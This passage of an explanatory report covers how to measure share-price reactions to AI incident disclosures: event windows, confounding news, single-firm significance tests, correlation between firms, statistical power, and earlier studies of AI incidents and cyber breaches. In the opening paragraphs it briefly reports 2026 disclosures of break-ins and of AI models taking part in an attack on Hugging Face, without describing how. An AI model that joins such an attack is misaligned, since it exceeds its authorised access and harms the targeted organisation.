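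Separating the disclosure from other news is even harder for Anthropic. Amazon, its largest outside shareholder among the companies discussed earlier, rose 15.3% on July 31 after reporting that its profit had more than tripled (Choe, 2026, *Stocks finish wild month with Amazon rising, Apple sinking*). Alphabet, another large shareholder, rose 6.88% (*Stock Market Update*). A researcher who used these two stocks as proxies without checking for other news would wrongly conclude that investors welcomed the disclosure of three break-ins. A 10% loss in Anthropic's value would have lowered Amazon's share price by less than 1%, and detecting that would require estimating the effect of Amazon's results on its share price to within a fraction of a percentage point.

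A longer window would also include more safety news, since the UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude came three trading days after July 30.

Some disclosures also contained product news. When OpenAI widened the scope of its case on July 28, it added that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Investors who had feared a delay to the next product would have read that as good news.

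### The dispute over car recalls

Economists argued over the same problem in the 1980s. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, ran an event study on dozens of car recalls and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls. Competitors' shareholders lost money too. The result suggested that investors punish companies severely for unsafe products, which would give companies a strong reason to avoid making them.

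Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car data, reclassifying some of the recalls and using "clean windows", which avoid overlap with other events. A carmaker may announce several recalls within a few weeks, so a long window around one recall can include the reaction to another, and a study can count the same fall in the share price twice. After these changes, the evidence that recalls caused significant losses largely disappeared.

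The reanalysis showed that the first estimate depended on how the researchers treated dates and overlaps. Removing events also makes a study less able to detect a small loss, so the reanalysis didn't prove that recalls cost shareholders nothing. Later work found losses again, including Brad Barber and Masako Darrough's 1996 study of twenty years of recalls by American and Japanese carmakers. Outside the car industry, *The effect of product recall announcements on shareholder wealth* (Davidson and Worrell, 1992) found negative abnormal returns, which were significantly worse when the company replaced the product. Recalls therefore probably do cost shareholders something, but the claim that the loss far exceeds the direct cost is much less secure.

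AI disclosures in 2026 overlap, as the recalls did. OpenAI's statements of July 21 and July 28 and Anthropic's of July 30 fall within eight trading days, so ten-day windows starting on those dates would all overlap, and the last two would share eight of their ten days. Researchers in the 1980s could drop the worst overlaps and still have a sample, but dropping these disclosures would leave almost nothing to study.

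### Four remedies and their costs

The most promising remedy is to shorten the event window to minutes, because this doesn't require dropping disclosures from the sample. Suppose an average of five pieces of news that affect a share's price arrive at random during a 390-minute trading session. The chance of no news is 68% in a given half-hour, but less than 1% over the whole session. Noise also falls, from 4% over a day to about 1.1% over half an hour, if the price is equally volatile throughout.

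To use a short window, the researcher needs to know the minute of publication, and the market has to be open. Anthropic gave only a date for its July post. A short window can also miss most of a real reaction if investors need time to understand the news. On July 21 they had about fifteen minutes before the close to read OpenAI's statement, and the analyst's guess about JFrog came the next day.

Starting the event window at the wrong time can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. On November 20, Anthropic's shares were down more than 10% at 7:25 am but 8.5% at the close, so they recovered slightly while the Nasdaq fell further. A study that dated the disclosure to 7:25 and attributed all later price movement to it would have found that the disclosure raised the share price.

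Researchers can also drop dates with other important news, as Hoffer and colleagues did. Dropping six of ten disclosures raises the standard error of the average by a factor of √(10 ÷ 4), or about 1.6. Any strict rule would drop both July disclosures, July 22 and July 31, and leave nothing to study. Dropping dates can also bias the average. If developers tend to publish their worst incidents on busy days, hoping fewer people will notice, the remaining sample contains the milder ones.

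The researcher should at least choose the rule for excluding dates before looking at returns, or it becomes tempting to drop the dates that don't fit the hypothesis. This is fairly easy for company results, because companies announce the dates in advance. Alphabet (2026) announced on July 8 that it would discuss its results on July 22 at 4:30 pm, so a researcher could have decided two weeks before OpenAI's statement to exclude any window that included results.

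A third remedy is to estimate the effect of the other news and subtract it. This works best for news that recurs. Amazon reports results every quarter, so a researcher can measure how its shares usually respond when profits beat forecasts by a given amount. But if, for illustration, such a prediction is typically wrong by 4 points, the corrected return for July 31 still has 4 points of noise, too much to detect the disclosure's likely effect on Amazon of under 1 point. One-off news is harder to subtract. Apple's agent plans and a disclosure on the same morning would each need a coefficient in the regression, and the two could not be estimated separately from that morning alone.

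Placebo dates show how large an effect the same method finds when there has been no disclosure, but they don't remove other news from the estimate. The test by Cohn and colleagues works this way. It requires a long history of returns, and Anthropic will not have 199 daily returns of its own until about September 2027. Researchers can already use the test to study how hundreds of older companies reacted.

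The placebo dates must also be comparable to the event date. Most of the 199 days before July 31 fell outside the weeks when large technology companies report earnings, so using them would make a big move on July 31 look more unusual than it was. Using only days from earlier reporting weeks would be fairer, but might leave only 30 or 40 days, too few to judge a result at the 1% level.

For OpenAI's July statement, a researcher could combine placebo dates with a short window. They could rank Microsoft's return from 3:45 pm to 4 pm on July 21 against its return in the same fifteen minutes on each of the previous 199 days. The time of day matters because trading is usually heaviest near the close. The short window would exclude the weakness in software shares on July 22 and the results that followed. But Microsoft's small exposure to OpenAI would still hide all but a very large loss.

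## Testing significance with few firms

A share price may fall after a disclosure by chance, since it also falls on ordinary days. A significance test estimates the p-value, which is how often a return at least as extreme would occur if the disclosure had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. The standard formulas for the p-value work well for averages over many unrelated firms. Studies of AI developers usually have only one firm, or a few whose share prices move together, and the formulas can then be badly wrong.

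### Why the usual test fails for one firm

The t-test compares the cumulative abnormal return with the share's ordinary noise:

t = cumulative abnormal return ÷ (s × √m)

Here s is the standard deviation of daily abnormal returns in the estimation window and m is the number of days in the event window. A result is significant at the 5% level if t is below −1.96 or above 1.96. The $400 billion developer in the first worked example lost 4.3% over two days. If s is 2%, t is −4.3 ÷ (2 × 1.41), or about −1.5, so its loss of $17 billion would not be significant.

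The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. An average over many independent firms roughly follows this curve even if the individual returns do not, but a single firm's return on a single day is not an average. Share returns have fat tails, meaning that very large moves are more common than the bell curve implies. Nguyen and Wolf (2023), in *Single-firm inference in event studies via the permutation test*, calculated how often the t-test gives false positives under one fat-tailed distribution. The rate was about twice what it should be at the 1% level (2.1%), nearly right at the 5% level (4.3%) and too low at the 10% level (6.6%).

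Changes in volatility distort significance tests more. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018), in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, give the example of a share whose daily noise normally has a standard deviation of 1%. A one-sided 5% test for falls then flags any fall of more than 1.645%. If the standard deviation is 2% on the event day, the test produces false positives about 21% of the time. If it is 0.5%, the false positive rate drops to 0.05%, but the test misses many real losses.

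The cut-off in that example is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is one-sided. Fisch and colleagues recommend one-sided tests in fraud cases, where only a fall in the share price after the truth comes out supports the investors' claim. A two-sided test is safer for AI disclosures because news of a more capable model can raise the price.

### Using the share's own history

Instead of relying on the bell curve, a researcher can compare the event day directly with ordinary days. Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single Firm, Single Event Studies*, proposed the sample-quantile test, or SQ test, after finding that the t-test performed poorly on US share returns from 2000 to 2007. With an estimation window of 100 days, a one-sided test at the 5% level works like this:

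1. Fit the market model and calculate the abnormal return on each of the 100 days.
2. Sort the 100 abnormal returns from lowest to highest.
3. Take the fifth lowest as the threshold.
4. Call the event day significant if its abnormal return is below the threshold.

If the event day is an ordinary day, its chance of being among the five lowest of the 101 days is 5 ÷ 101, or just under 5%. Fisch and colleagues applied the test to Halliburton, an oil services company whose investors had sued it for fraud. The test's threshold, based on 593 ordinary days, was −3.08%, compared with −2.87% from the bell curve.

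The SQ test needs a reasonably long history of returns. With 120 days, a test at the 1% level should use the "1.2th lowest" return, which doesn't exist. Rounding up to the second lowest gives a false-positive rate of 2 ÷ 121, or 1.7%. With ten daily returns, as Anthropic had in early December 2026, the p-value would be 1 ÷ 11, or 9%, even if the event day was worse than all ten. The test needs at least 19 ordinary days of returns before it can show significance at the 5% level.

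Gelbach and colleagues designed the SQ test for a single day, but Nguyen and Wolf's permutation test also handles longer event windows. The researcher pools the abnormal returns from the estimation and event windows, shuffles them, and recalculates t as if the shuffled order were the real one. The researcher repeats this at least 10,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of t values at least as extreme as the original, counting the original as one of them.

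In an invented example, the estimation window has four abnormal returns, +1%, −1%, +2% and −2%, and the two-day event window has −3% and −2.5%. Of the 15 possible pairs of days, only the actual event days have a combined return as low as −5.5%, so the one-sided p-value is 1 ÷ 15, or 6.7%. With 120 days in the estimation window instead of four, there would be 7,381 pairs, and much smaller p-values would be possible.

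If abnormal returns are independent and have the same distribution every day, the permutation test has the correct false-positive rate whatever the shape of that distribution. Its power, the probability of detecting a real effect, is almost as high as the t-test's. In simulations with normally distributed returns, where the t-test should do best, both tests detected the effect about half the time.

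Nguyen and Wolf also tried the test on Fiat Chrysler, whose shares had an abnormal return of −3.4% on May 23, 2016. That day the German newspaper *Bild* reported that the company might lose the right to sell cars in Germany over diesel emissions. In an investors' lawsuit against the company, the fall counted as significant with a p-value of 0.7%. Nguyen and Wolf got 3.3% with the t-test and 4.9% with the permutation test, so the fall is still significant at the 5% level, but only just.

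Neither test accounts for changes in volatility. A disclosure might make investors disagree more about a developer's value without lowering it on average. Any large move could then look like an effect on value. Nguyen and Wolf point out that one day's return is not enough to distinguish a change in the average from a change in volatility.

### What happened in the financial crisis

Baker (2016), in *Single-Firm Event Studies, Securities Fraud, and Financial Crisis*, measured how much this matters. He took 29 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and tested every trading day from August 9, 2007 to February 23, 2009, as if each had been an event. About 5% of days should have been significant at the 5% level. In the year before the crisis, the t-test and the SQ test both came close to that. During the crisis the results were very different:

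| Method | Estimation window in the year before the crisis | Estimation window of about 250 days before each test |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 22.8% | 10.8% |
| SQ test | 23.1% | 10.3% |
| t-test adjusted for market volatility | 5.3% | 5.0% |

The SQ test did no better than the t-test because its threshold also came from calmer days. Updating the estimation window roughly halved the error, but the window still lagged behind events. The adjustment in the last row uses the VIX, an index of the volatility that options traders expect over the next 30 days. When the VIX rises, the method raises its estimate of the noise in each share, so a move must be larger to count as significant.

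Market-wide volatility is a better explanation for the extra significant days than company news. Banks had plenty of news in 2008, which could account for some of those days, but Baker found nearly the same rates for 418 companies in the S&P 500. Rates also varied widely between companies. With the older estimation window, the volatility-adjusted test still flagged 38.7% of days for the insurer AIG and only 0.3% for the construction machinery maker Caterpillar.

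Adjusting for volatility can also make a fall more significant. Fisch and colleagues first found that Halliburton's fall on December 4, 2001 was not significant once they allowed for testing six dates. Sixteen ordinary days had seen larger falls. But the stock was more volatile on 15 of those days than on December 4, and the fall was significant after they adjusted for this.

AI shares were in a sell-off in late November 2026, so with a threshold from calmer months, too many days would probably have counted as significant. Adjusting for the VIX may not fully correct this, because AI shares can become more volatile while the rest of the market stays calm. A volatility measure for AI shares alone would be better, if a reliable one exists for those dates.

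### When the firms move together

Averaging over several developers reduces noise much less than it seems to if their shares move together. Suppose n firms each have daily noise σ, and the average correlation between their abnormal returns is r. The variance of their average abnormal return is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With six firms and r = 0.4, the second factor is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. The variance is three times what a test assuming independence would use, so the six firms carry only as much information as two independent ones. If σ is 3%, the standard error is 2.1%, compared with 1.2% under independence. A test at the 5% level that ignored the correlation would give false positives 26% of the time. Adding firms can't solve this, because the standard error never falls below σ × √r, which is 1.9% here.

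Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, showed that even low correlations cause serious errors when firms share an event date. They calculated in an earlier version of the paper, *Event-Study Methodology*, that a correlation of only 0.05 raises the false-positive rate of a 5% test to about 10% with ten firms and over 40% with a hundred.

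They corrected two common test statistics. Both begin by dividing each firm's abnormal return by that firm's usual noise, so that volatile shares count for less, and then take the average, A. James Patell's statistic is approximately A√n. A later one by Boehmer, Musumeci and Poulsen, known as BMP, also divides by the spread of the standardized returns across firms on the event day, which allows for higher volatility that day. The corrected versions are

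Patell ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)r)

BMP × √((1 − r) ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r))

The BMP correction includes 1 − r because correlated returns lie close together, so the spread across firms underestimates their variance. For six firms with r = 0.4, the corrections reduce a test statistic of 3 to 1.7 for Patell and 1.3 for BMP, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

Estimating r from the estimation window assumes that the disclosure didn't change it. The corrected BMP statistic was also less reliable in simulations with only ten firms, so it may not work well with six. For fewer than ten firms, Nguyen and Wolf suggest extending the permutation test. If all the firms share the same windows, the researcher shuffles whole days, keeping each day's returns together. This preserves the correlation between firms, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate it.

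Adding an AI factor to the market model is another way to reduce r. If it lowered r from 0.4 to 0.05, the variance for six firms would be only 1.25 times what it would be if their returns were independent. But the factor could also absorb part of an industry-wide reaction to the disclosure.

### One treated firm and a few comparisons

Difference-in-differences has a similar problem when only one firm is treated. The estimated effect fits the treated firm's change exactly, which leaves nothing to show how noisy that firm usually is. Clustering the standard errors by firm doesn't help and can make them far too small. More comparison firms give a better estimate of the common trend but don't reduce the treated firm's own noise.

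In 2011 Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed estimating this noise from the comparison firms. If 50 untreated firms had unexplained changes in customer numbers mostly between −4% and +4%, a treated firm's change of −7% would be unusual. Their method assumes that the treated firm is as noisy as the others. Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto showed in 2019 that it produces too many significant results when the treated group has few people, because averages over few people vary more, and too few when the group is large. They correct for this by estimating how noise depends on size and rescaling the comparisons. If a young developer's customer growth is normally twice as volatile as that of its older rivals, the range widens to −8% to +8%, and a fall of 7% is no longer unusual.

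Placebo ranking is simpler. The researcher pretends that each comparison firm was the treated one, repeats the calculation, and ranks the real estimate among the placebo estimates. With one treated firm and six comparison firms, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 7, or 14%, however large the effect is. A p-value of 5% requires at least 19 comparison firms, far more than the number of large AI developers.

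Researchers can use the same ranking with synthetic control by building a synthetic version of every untreated firm as well as the treated one, then measuring the gap between each firm and its synthetic version. The usual statistic divides the typical gap after the event by the typical gap before it, because a firm that matched its synthetic version poorly before the event will have large gaps afterwards even if the event had no effect. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used this test in 2010 to study California's tobacco control programme. California had the highest ratio of 39 states, which gave a p-value of 1 ÷ 39, or 2.6%. In a study of seven AI developers, the lowest possible p-value would be 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%.

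If two of the seven developers disclosed incidents on the same date, the researcher could rank that pair among all 21 possible pairs, and the smallest possible p-value would be 4.8%. But this treats every pair as equally likely to have had incidents. Developers that test more autonomous agents are probably more likely to have incidents, and their customer numbers may also be more volatile.

A researcher can avoid the limit set by the number of firms by ranking dates instead of firms, as in the regression test against pre-event days. If the gap between the treated firm and its rivals was larger on the event day than on any of 199 ordinary days, the p-value is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. The firms no longer need to be equally noisy, but the event day must be comparable with the other days, apart from any effect of the disclosure.

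This is often reasonable for daily returns in calm markets, but much less so for monthly customer numbers, because growth changes over time and neighbouring months resemble each other. Researchers can preserve these patterns by shifting the whole series in a circle instead of shuffling it, but 24 months then provide only 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 24, or 4.2%. The test also relies on two years of data, during which the developer may have changed completely.

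### How large a loss a test can detect

A valid test may still have little chance of detecting a realistic loss. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect an effect 80% of the time, the effect must be about

2.8 × σ × √m ÷ √n

where σ is now daily abnormal volatility, m is the number of days in the event window and n is the number of independent events. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which gets the estimate to the threshold, and 0.84, which puts 80% of possible estimates beyond it.

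If σ is 3%, a one-day loss from a single event must be about 8.4% to be detectable, or $34 billion for a developer worth $400 billion. A loss measured over five days must be about 19%. Detecting an average one-day loss of 1% takes about 71 independent events. Anthropic has residual volatility of 7% and a market value of about $1.6 trillion at the December 3 price, so a one-day loss would have to be nearly 20%, or over $300 billion, to be detectable.

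When power is low, the significant estimates are also too large. With noise of 3%, only an estimate beyond 5.9% can be significant, so a true loss of 3% passes the test only when chance makes it look about twice as large:

| True loss | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 7.1% | 7.1 times |
| 3% | 17% | 7.5% | 2.5 times |
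| 6% | 52% | 8.3% | 1.4 times |
| 8.4% | 80% | 9.5% | 1.1 times |

Even if the true loss were zero, the significant estimates would average about 7% in size. A significant estimate of 7% is therefore very weak evidence of how large the loss was. When the true loss is 1%, about one in six significant estimates has the wrong sign, suggesting that the disclosure raised the share price.

Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (2015), argued that low power and other news on the same day cause courts to overestimate damages in fraud cases. They recommended that experts report the power of their studies. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, developed estimators that correct this overestimation using the actual distribution of daily returns. They also argued that low power leaves companies with too little incentive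 to avoid fraud. Courts can therefore miss many price effects and award too much when they detect one.

Others have questioned the 5% threshold. Fisch and colleagues point out that nobody has justified it in terms of legal standards of proof. A civil court asks whether a claim is more likely true than false, but a p-value is the chance of seeing such evidence if the claim is false. *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation* raises the same objection and warns that the threshold may weaken the enforcement of fraud law, because power is low even for large frauds. Relaxing the threshold to 10% helps only a little, since it raises the chance of detecting a 3% loss from 17% to 26% but doubles false positives.

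Reducing noise is usually more effective. In the earlier example, a half-hour event window cut noise from 4% to about 1.1%, which lowers the detectable loss from 11% to about 3%.

### What a null result means

An insignificant result is weak evidence that a disclosure cost nothing. Suppose that before the test a researcher thinks a disclosure is equally likely to cost 3% or nothing, and daily noise is again 3%. The result will be insignificant 83% of the time if there is a loss and 95% of the time if there isn't. An insignificant result therefore lowers the probability of a loss from 50% to 47%, while a significant one would raise it to 77%. This is why Fisch and colleagues consider significant results much stronger evidence than insignificant ones.

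A confidence interval gives readers more information than the word "insignificant". If the estimate is −2% with a standard error of 3%, the 95% interval runs from −7.9% to +3.9%. For the $400 billion developer, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about $32 billion to a gain of about $16 billion. An interval from −0.4% to +0.3% would also include zero, but it would rule out any large loss.

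A researcher who wants to show that disclosures cost firms little should set a threshold in advance. If the threshold is an average loss of 2%, the whole confidence interval must lie above −2%. With noise of 3%, this takes at least nine independent events, even if the estimate is exactly zero.

The interval can also be built from the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days, without assuming they follow a bell curve. Suppose 95% of those returns fall between −5% and +4%, and the abnormal return on the event day is −7%. Subtracting each end of the ordinary range from −7% gives a 95% interval of −11% to −2% for the effect. The interval is lopsided because this share's ordinary falls tend to be larger than its gains. Like the SQ test, this method needs a long history and stable volatility.

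These intervals cover only chance variation. They don't allow for spillovers, a wrong event date or other news that day, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Choosing among many analyses

A researcher with several possible event windows can find a significant result by trying them all. The Fiat Chrysler case shows how much the window matters. All four windows below centre on the day of the newspaper report, and the p-values come from the permutation test:

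| Event window | Cumulative abnormal return | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −3.4% | 4.9% |
| 3 days | −2.3% | 29.8% |
| 5 days | −6.8% | 6.5% |
| 7 days | −10.3% | 3.3% |

The investors' expert could report the seven-day window and the company's expert the three-day window, and both calculations would be correct. AI disclosures offer even more choices. The hypothetical developer in the July 2026 example had five plausible event windows, and the comparison of counterfactual returns used six methods. Applying each method to each window gives 30 estimates, and considering other possible disclosure dates would add more.

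Testing several disclosures also makes false positives more likely. With six independent dates and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 26%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which the court used in the Halliburton case, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. P-values of 1.2%, 3% and 20% become 3.6%, 6% and 20%, so only the first remains significant.

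Some claims require two results at once, for example that a developer's shares fell and a rival's rose. Fisch and colleagues argue that the significance threshold for each result should then be loosened to about 22%, because two independent tests at that level would both pass by chance only 5% of the time. The 5% figure assumes that neither effect is real. If the developer's loss is real and easy to detect, the claim about the rival rests on a test with a 22% false-positive rate. Keeping a 5% threshold for each test is safer when the researcher wants to show that both effects are real.

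Preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results, is the best protection against choosing a convenient analysis. A market study's plan should specify how to identify the disclosure and its date, which event window, return model and comparison firms to use, and what other news would exclude a date. It should also name one main test and state its statistical power. The researcher can still run other analyses, but readers will know that those were not the main test.

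Nobody can preregister a fully blind study of the July 2026 disclosures, because the prices are already public. A researcher can still compare methods on ordinary dates, choose the one with the best error rates, and only then apply it to July. Another option is to report all 30 estimates instead of one. Counting how many are significant would be misleading, because the estimates share much of the same data. The researcher can instead calculate the median of the 30 estimates for the event date and for each of 199 ordinary dates, then rank the event date's median among them.

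Preregistration works better for future disclosures, especially if researchers commit to publishing whatever they find. Suppose 30 disclosures on unrelated dates each lower the developer's share price by 3%, and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 3%. About five of the 30 studies would find a significant effect, and if only those were published, the average published loss would be about 7.5%. Averaging all 30 estimates, including the insignificant ones, would give a result close to the true 3%, with a standard error of 0.55%.

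## What studies of AI incidents and data breaches have found

There appears to be no published event study of the AI incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026, and there is little evidence on earlier incidents. In March 2026, Alfi and Cone wrote in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knew the true financial impact of AI incidents because there was no consistent way to track them.

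Researchers have published more on related kinds of news than on AI incidents. Risk news draws investors' attention to what AI could do wrong, even if no company has had an incident. Capability news shows what AI can do. Both can move share prices, but those movements don't measure what an incident costs the company responsible. Data breaches are a closer comparison, because a particular company has to admit to a particular failure.

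### Five financial firms and a loss of 21%

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US banks and financial services firms that had AI incidents. Their average cumulative abnormal return was −21.04%, and the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

A 21% loss would be extraordinary for a bank. If a large bank's abnormal returns typically vary by 1.5% a day, they typically vary by about 2.6% over three days, and a 21% loss is eight times that. In September 2017, shares in Equifax, a credit-reporting company, fell by about 14% the day after it disclosed one of the worst data breaches on record. An average AI incident at a bank is unlikely to have caused a larger fall.

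Several things could produce such a large average:

- **One firm could dominate it.** If four of the five lost 5% each, the fifth must have lost 85%. Banks do lose that much when they fail, but rarely because of AI.
- **The incidents could have fallen in a banking crisis.** A model fitted in calm months would then count much of the crisis as a reaction to AI.
- **The window could be long.** An abnormal return of −0.35% a day adds up to −21% over 60 trading days.
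- **The calculation could add up incidents instead of averaging them.** Ten incidents at −2.1% each give −21%.
- **The units could be wrong.** A loss of 0.21% would look more natural beside an industry loss of 0.13%.

These are guesses, but a list of the five firms' returns, day by day, would settle most of them.

The industry loss may not be a spillover either. If the firm with the incident made up about 0.6% of the industry index, its 21% fall would lower the index by 0.13%, even if no other share price changed.

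Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker operating cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have weakened the firms, but firms already in trouble may also have introduced AI less carefully.

### A larger sample of failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. It found that the failures lowered firm value on average. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures led to larger losses than earlier ones. Accuracy failures led to the largest losses, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

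The overall result is more credible than the one for five banks, because a study of 120 unrelated events with daily noise of 2% has an 80% chance of detecting an average one-day loss of 0.5%. The ranking of failure types is less certain. If the sample splits evenly, each type has only 30 events, and two types would have to differ by about 1.4 percentage points for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

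Still, the ranking makes commercial sense, because a company whose product gives wrong answers loses sales, while the people harmed by an unfair system are often not the company's customers. The larger losses in recent years could mean that investors now take AI failures more seriously, or just that AI makes up more of what these companies sell.

### What the incident databases could support

A much larger study is possible in principle. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 AI incidents with securities filings and matched 1,901 of them. They suggest linking the same incidents to share returns.

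An event study of the matched incidents would be difficult because five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of them. Those companies have had about 290 incidents each on average since January 2016, or one every nine trading days. A 120-day estimation window would contain about 13 other incidents at the same company, so a researcher would struggle to find a period of normal returns. The dates would also need checking, because they may not be the days investors learned of the incidents. For 1,036 incidents, the date is when the harm began, and for the other 865 it is the date under which a database lists the incident.

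The developers of most interest are largely missing from the share-price analysis. OpenAI has more incidents in the data than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, but it had no share price to match them to.

Tianqi Jiang and others (2026), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. Investors may have priced in part of the loss when they read the warning. But companies that list many risks may also be larger, so an incident matters less to the whole company. The share of S&P 500 companies that call AI a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, so investors may now learn very little from a warning.

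### A fatal crash and a chatbot's mistake

Formal event studies of driverless-car crashes and chatbot errors are hard to find, and press reports are a poor substitute. On Thursday, June 30, 2016, US regulators announced an investigation into the death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. Business Insider's *The Tesla Autopilot crash is 'a blip on the radar'* reported that the shares fell in after-hours trading but rose to $216.50 on Friday and ended the week up. But two days later, Fortune (2016) reported "modest losses".

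The two accounts differ mainly because they use different windows, and neither adjusts for market-wide movements. The weekly gain is especially misleading because it includes nearly four sessions from before the announcement, in a week when US shares were recovering from Britain's vote to leave the EU.

A competitor's announcement confounds the market reaction to the best-known chatbot error. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% on February 8, 2023, after reporters noticed that an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a false statement about a space telescope. Journalists put the cost of the mistake at $100 billion. Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine, with OpenAI's technology, the day before, so some investors may have sold Alphabet because it seemed to be falling behind rather than because of a safety failure.

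### Data breaches: a small average loss

Economists have examined the effect of breaches on share prices since at least 2003, and most have found small losses. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 news items about attacks on US listed companies from 2012 to 2022. They predicted returns with the Fama-French three-factor model, estimated over the 250 trading days ending 50 days before each item.

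| Event window | Cumulative abnormal return | t |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the news | −0.15% | −2.16 |
| 3 days | −0.30% | −2.22 |
| 5 days | −0.36% | −1.86 |
| 11 days | −0.39% | −1.52 |
| 21 days | −0.19% | −0.57 |

The loss is significant in the two shortest windows and hardly grows after that, as one would expect if investors react at once.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali convert the three-day loss into $619 million per company by multiplying 0.30% by the average market value of $206 billion. This probably overstates the dollar loss, because the largest companies dominate that average and seem to have lost the smallest percentage of their value. For items in widely read media, companies with below-median assets lost 0.79% and the others lost 0.06%.

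Their evidence on severity is weak. Companies lost 0.50% on the day of the news after severe attacks and 0.14% after milder ones, but over three days they lost less after severe attacks (0.23%) than after milder ones (0.30%). Only 18 of the 776 items count as severe. The evidence on repeated attacks is somewhat better. Companies lost 0.79% over three days after a first attack and 0.14% after later ones, although the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level (t ≈ −1.8).

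Companies with above-median scores for data privacy policy lost about 1.5 points more than the rest, after controls for size, debt and other characteristics. Investors may punish a company more when it fails at something it was supposed to be good at. If so, an AI developer that markets itself as safe would lose more from an incident than one that doesn't.

### What happened when researchers corrected the standard errors

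Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, covered the same years and reached a different conclusion. They started with 106,248 headlines and filtered them down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. Their average loss over three days was larger than in the other study, at 0.74%. In a narrower sample of 126 incidents at 48 companies, all with complete price histories, it was 0.84%. But its significance depended on the test:

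| Test on the 126 incidents | t |
|---|---|
| No correction | −2.58 |
| Patell, corrected for correlation between firms | −2.10 |
| BMP, corrected for correlation and for volatility around the incidents | −1.23 |

The estimated loss is the same in every row, but the tests differ in how much of it chance could explain. Both corrected tests adjust for correlation in the same way. Their results differ by a factor of about 1.7 because abnormal returns were about 1.7 times as spread out around the incidents as on ordinary days, and only the BMP test accounts for this.

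The allowance for correlation is more debatable. Kolari and Pynnönen designed it for firms that share an event date, but these incidents are spread over almost nine years and few of their windows can overlap. Two companies' shares may move together on a given day, but that creates almost no link between one company's return in 2015 and the other's in 2021. The average correlation was 0.012, but the formula still raises the standard error by a factor of 1.25 if n is the number of companies, or about 1.6 if it is the number of incidents. Without this allowance, the t in the last row would be between about −1.54 and −1.95. The average loss would still not be significant at the 5% level, but it could come very close.

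The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The last row implies a standard error of about 0.7 points (0.84 ÷ 1.23) and a 95% interval from roughly −2.2% to +0.5%. The 0.30% loss in the larger study is well within that interval.

The larger study's t-value already allows for volatility around the news because it is calculated from the spread of returns in the event windows (−0.303% ÷ (3.80% ÷ √776) = −2.22). However, the calculation treats all 776 items as independent. An average correlation of just 0.0004 between pairs of items would make the result insignificant. Several companies hit by one attack, or several articles about one incident, could easily produce that much correlation.

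Maréchal and colleagues conclude that companies lose market value after only some types of incident, above all data breaches, where the average loss is 1.3%. But they compared eleven types. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Their estimate for healthcare companies, a loss of 5.2%, is even less reliable, because its t-value is −1.6 and it becomes a gain of 1.4% in the narrower sample. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) reports the same main results, but it is an earlier version of the same study, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

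### Incidents that companies called material

Most breaches in news databases are minor, so losses might be larger for incidents that companies judged important to investors. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers all 54 reports that 36 companies had filed under the US rule on material cyber incidents by November 12, 2025. The shares fell by an average of 3.07% from the close before the filing to the close five trading days after it (t = −2.41).

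This is a raw return, with no adjustment for the market and no comparison firms. The calculation also counts every filing as a separate incident, although 15 companies filed more than once. UnitedHealth, a health insurer, filed three times, probably with updates on a single attack in 2024. If only the 36 companies count as independent observations, the t-statistic shrinks to about −2.0. The return may leave out some of the loss if the news came out before the filing.

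Block found that companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49%, while larger ones gained 0.43%. But Block sorted companies by their market value when the data was collected, not before each incident. A company worth $2.2 billion that lost 15% after its filing could therefore be counted as small because of that loss. This makes small companies look more vulnerable even if size has no effect. The other studies also found larger losses at small companies, so the pattern is probably real, but Block's figures exaggerate it.

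### How far breach results carry over to AI developers

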